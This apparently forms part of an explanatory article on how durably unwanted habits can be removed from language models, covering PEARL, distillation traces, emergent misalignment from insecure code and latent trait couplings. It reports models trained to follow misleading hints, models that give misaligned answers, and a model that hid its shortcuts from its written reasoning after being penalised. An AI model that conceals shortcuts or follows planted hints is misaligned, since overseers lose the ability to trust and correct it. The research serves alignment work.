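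To check whether losing any first language makes a network quicker to learn another, Plantinga and colleagues also trained networks on English, then French, then German. Networks that had learned German earlier still needed 12.8% fewer steps than this comparison group, so most of their advantage came from the earlier German training. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the earliest layers, which process the basic features of sound, with those of a network trained only on French. The trace of German in these layers levelled off after about 15,000 training updates on French rather than disappearing.

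This is good evidence that a network can retain something useful from a skill it no longer shows. But savings of 14% mean that the networks still had to repeat most of the training. The French training also only left German out, whereas a developer who wants to remove a habit trains against it directly.

An internal trace can also survive when behaviour seems clean. In another experiment, Rupa and Andy taught a network nine secrets and then had it imitate the predictions of a teacher network that had never memorised them. This procedure, called distillation, reduced the probability of the secret it remembered least well from 98% to about 0.003%. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether an opening phrase belonged to a memorised secret, and tested it on a phrase left out of its training. Its best accuracy was 92.2% in the distilled network and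 66.1% in the teacher. Editing the weights that held the secrets left the accuracy at 100%.

Such a trace may be unable to revive the behaviour. When Rupa and Andy removed the activity that the classifier relied on from one layer of a language model, the model still recited its memorised text almost as well as before. The trace and the recitation therefore seem to depend on largely separate activity. Rupa and Andy did not include the distilled network in their relearning test, so it is unclear whether that network would have relearned its secrets faster than the teacher could learn them.

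### Removing a habit of following hints

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, gave language models bad habits, removed the habits in several ways and then tried to bring them back. For one habit, they trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four-fifths of the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, for example by attributing it to an expert, and the sample answer followed the hint.

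The researchers then looked at new questions that the model answered correctly without a hint, and counted how often a hint made it switch to the wrong option. This rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after the training. They tried to lower it with 1,000 other questions that also came with misleading hints, using four main methods:

- In supervised training, the model imitated sound reasoning that ended in the right answer.
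- In GRPO, it wrote four answers to each question. The right option earned 1, the hinted option −1 and any other option −0.2.
- Gradient ascent made the sample answers that followed hints less likely, while the model practised ordinary answers to questions without hints.
- PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, added new starting points to GRPO.

PEARL, a method devised by He and colleagues, starts with a collection of answers in which the model follows the hint. During training, they cut one of these answers at a random point, perhaps just after it mentions the hint, and have the model continue from there. They reward only the continuation and compare it only with other continuations from the same point.

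Ordinary GRPO runs out of useful comparisons as the habit disappears, even though the model may never have been trained to stop following a hint once it has started. PEARL continues to supply partial responses that have started to follow a hint.

PEARL also ignores answers that are wrong in some other way. Under the GRPO scoring, a group with one hinted answer and three other wrong ones has an average reward of −0.4. Each of the three scores −0.2, which is above average, so the update reinforces them just for avoiding the hint.

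The table shows the percentage of gpt-oss-20b's correct answers that a hint could overturn. The last three columns show this percentage after further training on examples that followed hints, or on unrelated mathematics and programming.

| Method | After removal | 500 hint-following examples | 2,000 hint-following examples | 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
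| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

Gradient ascent lowered the rate of following hints only to 44.7%. The other methods all made the model follow hints less than it had originally, but supervised training and GRPO left it open to a strong return of the habit after 2,000 examples. The model trained with PEARL still followed hints less often than the original model.

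Half-finished mistakes alone do not explain PEARL's advantage. When He and colleagues used them in supervised training, where the model imitated a fixed recovery instead of writing its own, the rate rose to 35.4% after 2,000 examples, the same as with ordinary supervised training. The model also wrote up to three times as many answers under PEARL as under GRPO. When GRPO used eight answers per question instead of four, its rate after 2,000 examples was above 20%, so the extra answers may explain part of the difference.

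The rise after unrelated training could be a relapse or a drift back towards the model's original behaviour. The original model already followed 26.1% of hints, and general practice in mathematics and programming may have moved the retrained model back in that direction without reviving anything it had learned from the 2,000 bad examples. It would help to give an original model only the removal training, followed by the same unrelated training. If its hint-following rate rose as much, the rise would not depend on the implanted habit.

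The ranking changed in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Supervised training reduced hint-following from 71.9% to 3.9%, and PEARL reduced it to 1.6%. After training on 500 examples that followed hints, both models followed hints about 7.5% of the time, but after 2,000, the supervised model did so less often than the PEARL model. He and colleagues suggest that supervised training did well because its examples directly targeted the hints.

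GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B unless a round of supervised training came first. By itself, it left the rate at 74.8% and roughly halved the model's accuracy on questions without hints. Before removal, the model had answered only 9.7% of the questions with hints correctly, so about two-thirds of groups of four would contain no right answer to reinforce. This is the problem of the untested alternative again. The 6,000 unrelated examples then lowered the rate from 74.8% to 5.2%, so unrelated training can remove a habit as well as restore one.

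Gradient ascent reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of following hints to 0.6%, the lowest of any method, but only because the model could no longer answer the questions. It answered just 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly.

A model might also give the right answer while its reasoning still supports the hinted one. He and colleagues checked for this in a small sample of 30 questions. Among correct final answers, the share with reasoning that pointed to the hinted option fell from 33% before removal to 7% or less with every method, so the training had changed more than the final answer.

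### Removing a habit with no clear trigger

To create a broader habit, He and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, as in earlier research by others. A second model judged 29.5% of its answers to be misaligned, meaning clearly at odds with human values. Because this habit had no particular trigger to target, the researchers tried to remove it with 500 examples of safe, helpful advice. They then trained the models on the insecure code again, for up to three passes.

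The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of supervised training here.

| Model | Before insecure code | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never had the habit | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Habit removed by supervised training | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Habit removed by GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Habit removed by PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

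The original model serves as the naive control. All three treated models relearned the habit more slowly than the original model learned it, the opposite of savings. As in animals, though, slow relearning is poor evidence that the habit was erased. Training on the safe advice may have made the model resistant to the insecure code, which could hide any savings left by the old habit.

The missing control is an original model that never had the habit but receives the same removal training. If it then learned from the insecure code even more slowly than the treated models did, that would be evidence of savings, meaning that the old habit made relearning easier. If it learned at the same speed, there would be no such evidence.

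The short round of supervised training may have made GRPO's results less durable. Without it, GRPO reduced misaligned answers to 0.25%, and they rose to only 3.2% after 18,000 examples. GRPO also did better with more answers per prompt, but when both methods used 24, the final rates were 1.5% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL, so the number of answers can't explain PEARL's remaining advantage. The 6,000 unrelated examples did not revive the habit with any of the methods tested, and in the supervised model they reduced it from 3.6% to 0.9%.

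Neither habit in these experiments was a superstition, because the models learned both by imitation and reward played no part until the removal stage. A habit that grew slowly over a long run of reinforcement learning might be more deeply embedded than one learned from a few thousand examples. The results are still useful for choosing a remedy, because they show that two models can behave almost equally well after treatment but differ greatly after more training.

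### When a behaviour is absent from every test

A model can learn a habit that it doesn't show in tests until later training brings it out. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained two language models on documents about invented characters with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explained science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends. After training on the Ducky documents, neither model discouraged friendships in any test answer.

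In the second stage, the researchers trained the models to explain science like a rubber duck, using examples that did not mention friendship. The models began to discourage friendships too. Across three characters and both models, the trait that this stage did not target appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared in models that had the second stage without the documents. In the one model they tested, training on a similar but different trait produced the untargeted trait at most 10% of the time.

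Even without further training, one of the models showed the other trait in about half of its answers when a system prompt told it to adopt the first. This resembles renewal, except that the models had never shown the behaviour before, so there had been no habit to extinguish. The experiment suggests that a habit a developer has removed may be absent on one set of prompts but still appear on another.

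### What each remedy leaves in place

The table compares the main remedies by what they change and what they leave alone.

| Remedy | What it changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The current prompt | The whole habit in the weights |
| Penalty during further training | Behaviour that the model produces and the grader detects | The habit in untested situations or less visible forms |
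| Supervised retraining | Answers to prompts like the examples | Learning that makes the habit easier to revive |
| PEARL | The above, plus recovery after a bad start | Some ability to relearn the habit |
| Distillation into the same network | The network's predictions | An internal trace of the old learning |
| Filtering the training data | What the next model learns | The habit in the current model, and causes the filter misses |
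| Restarting from an earlier checkpoint | All learning since the checkpoint | Earlier learning, and the cause of the habit |

An instruction, such as OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex, is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to undo.

A penalty changes the weights only in response to what the grader can detect. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model discussed its shortcuts less openly and took a larger share of them without mentioning it. A developer who penalises a phrase such as "Good question" therefore also needs to look for other phrases that serve the same purpose.

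GRPO can reinforce a good answer only if the model happens to produce one. Supervised retraining avoids this problem because the developer supplies the answer. Its weakness is that the model practises only answers that are clean from beginning to end. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that further training easily undoes changes to a model's outputs, and that changes to its internal representations last longer.

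Whether distillation removes a habit depends on which network is the student. In Rupa and Andy's experiment, the student was the network that had memorised the secrets, so it started with its old weights. A new network trained to imitate a clean teacher would have no old weights to preserve the secrets. But the developer would first need a clean teacher that is good at everything else the model has to do, and a teacher with the habit could pass it on.

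Filtering the training data protects the next model from a habit if the filter removes the cause before training begins, but it doesn't change a model that already has the habit. OpenAI added its filter for creature words after GPT-5.5 had started training.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is the only remedy in the table certain to remove everything the model learned after that point, including anything useful. Older experiments with game-playing and simulated robotic agents show that restarting can be worthwhile despite this loss. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 experiences, then updated it 100,000 times on them. The agent never recovered, even after almost a million new experiences.

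In a related experiment, the researchers trained an agent too heavily on its experience while it was still gathering more, and it performed poorly. A new agent given all of that stored experience learned quickly, which showed that the data were good enough but the old agent's network could no longer use them. Periodically resetting some or all of the network, while keeping the stored experience, raised average scores on a set of simulated control tasks from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another.

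Keeping the old data is a good idea when the data are sound. If the data or the reward caused the habit, a restarted model will probably learn it again. A superstition in the strict sense began with a run of luck, so a model restarted with a new random seed might learn another superstition or none. A habit that keeps returning across runs therefore probably has a cause other than luck.

The developer also has to choose a checkpoint from before the model began learning the habit, which may be earlier than the first sign of it. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, the model trained only on text about Ducky would have looked like a safe place to restart because it had never discouraged a friendship. It began doing so after only some harmless training in talking like a rubber duck.
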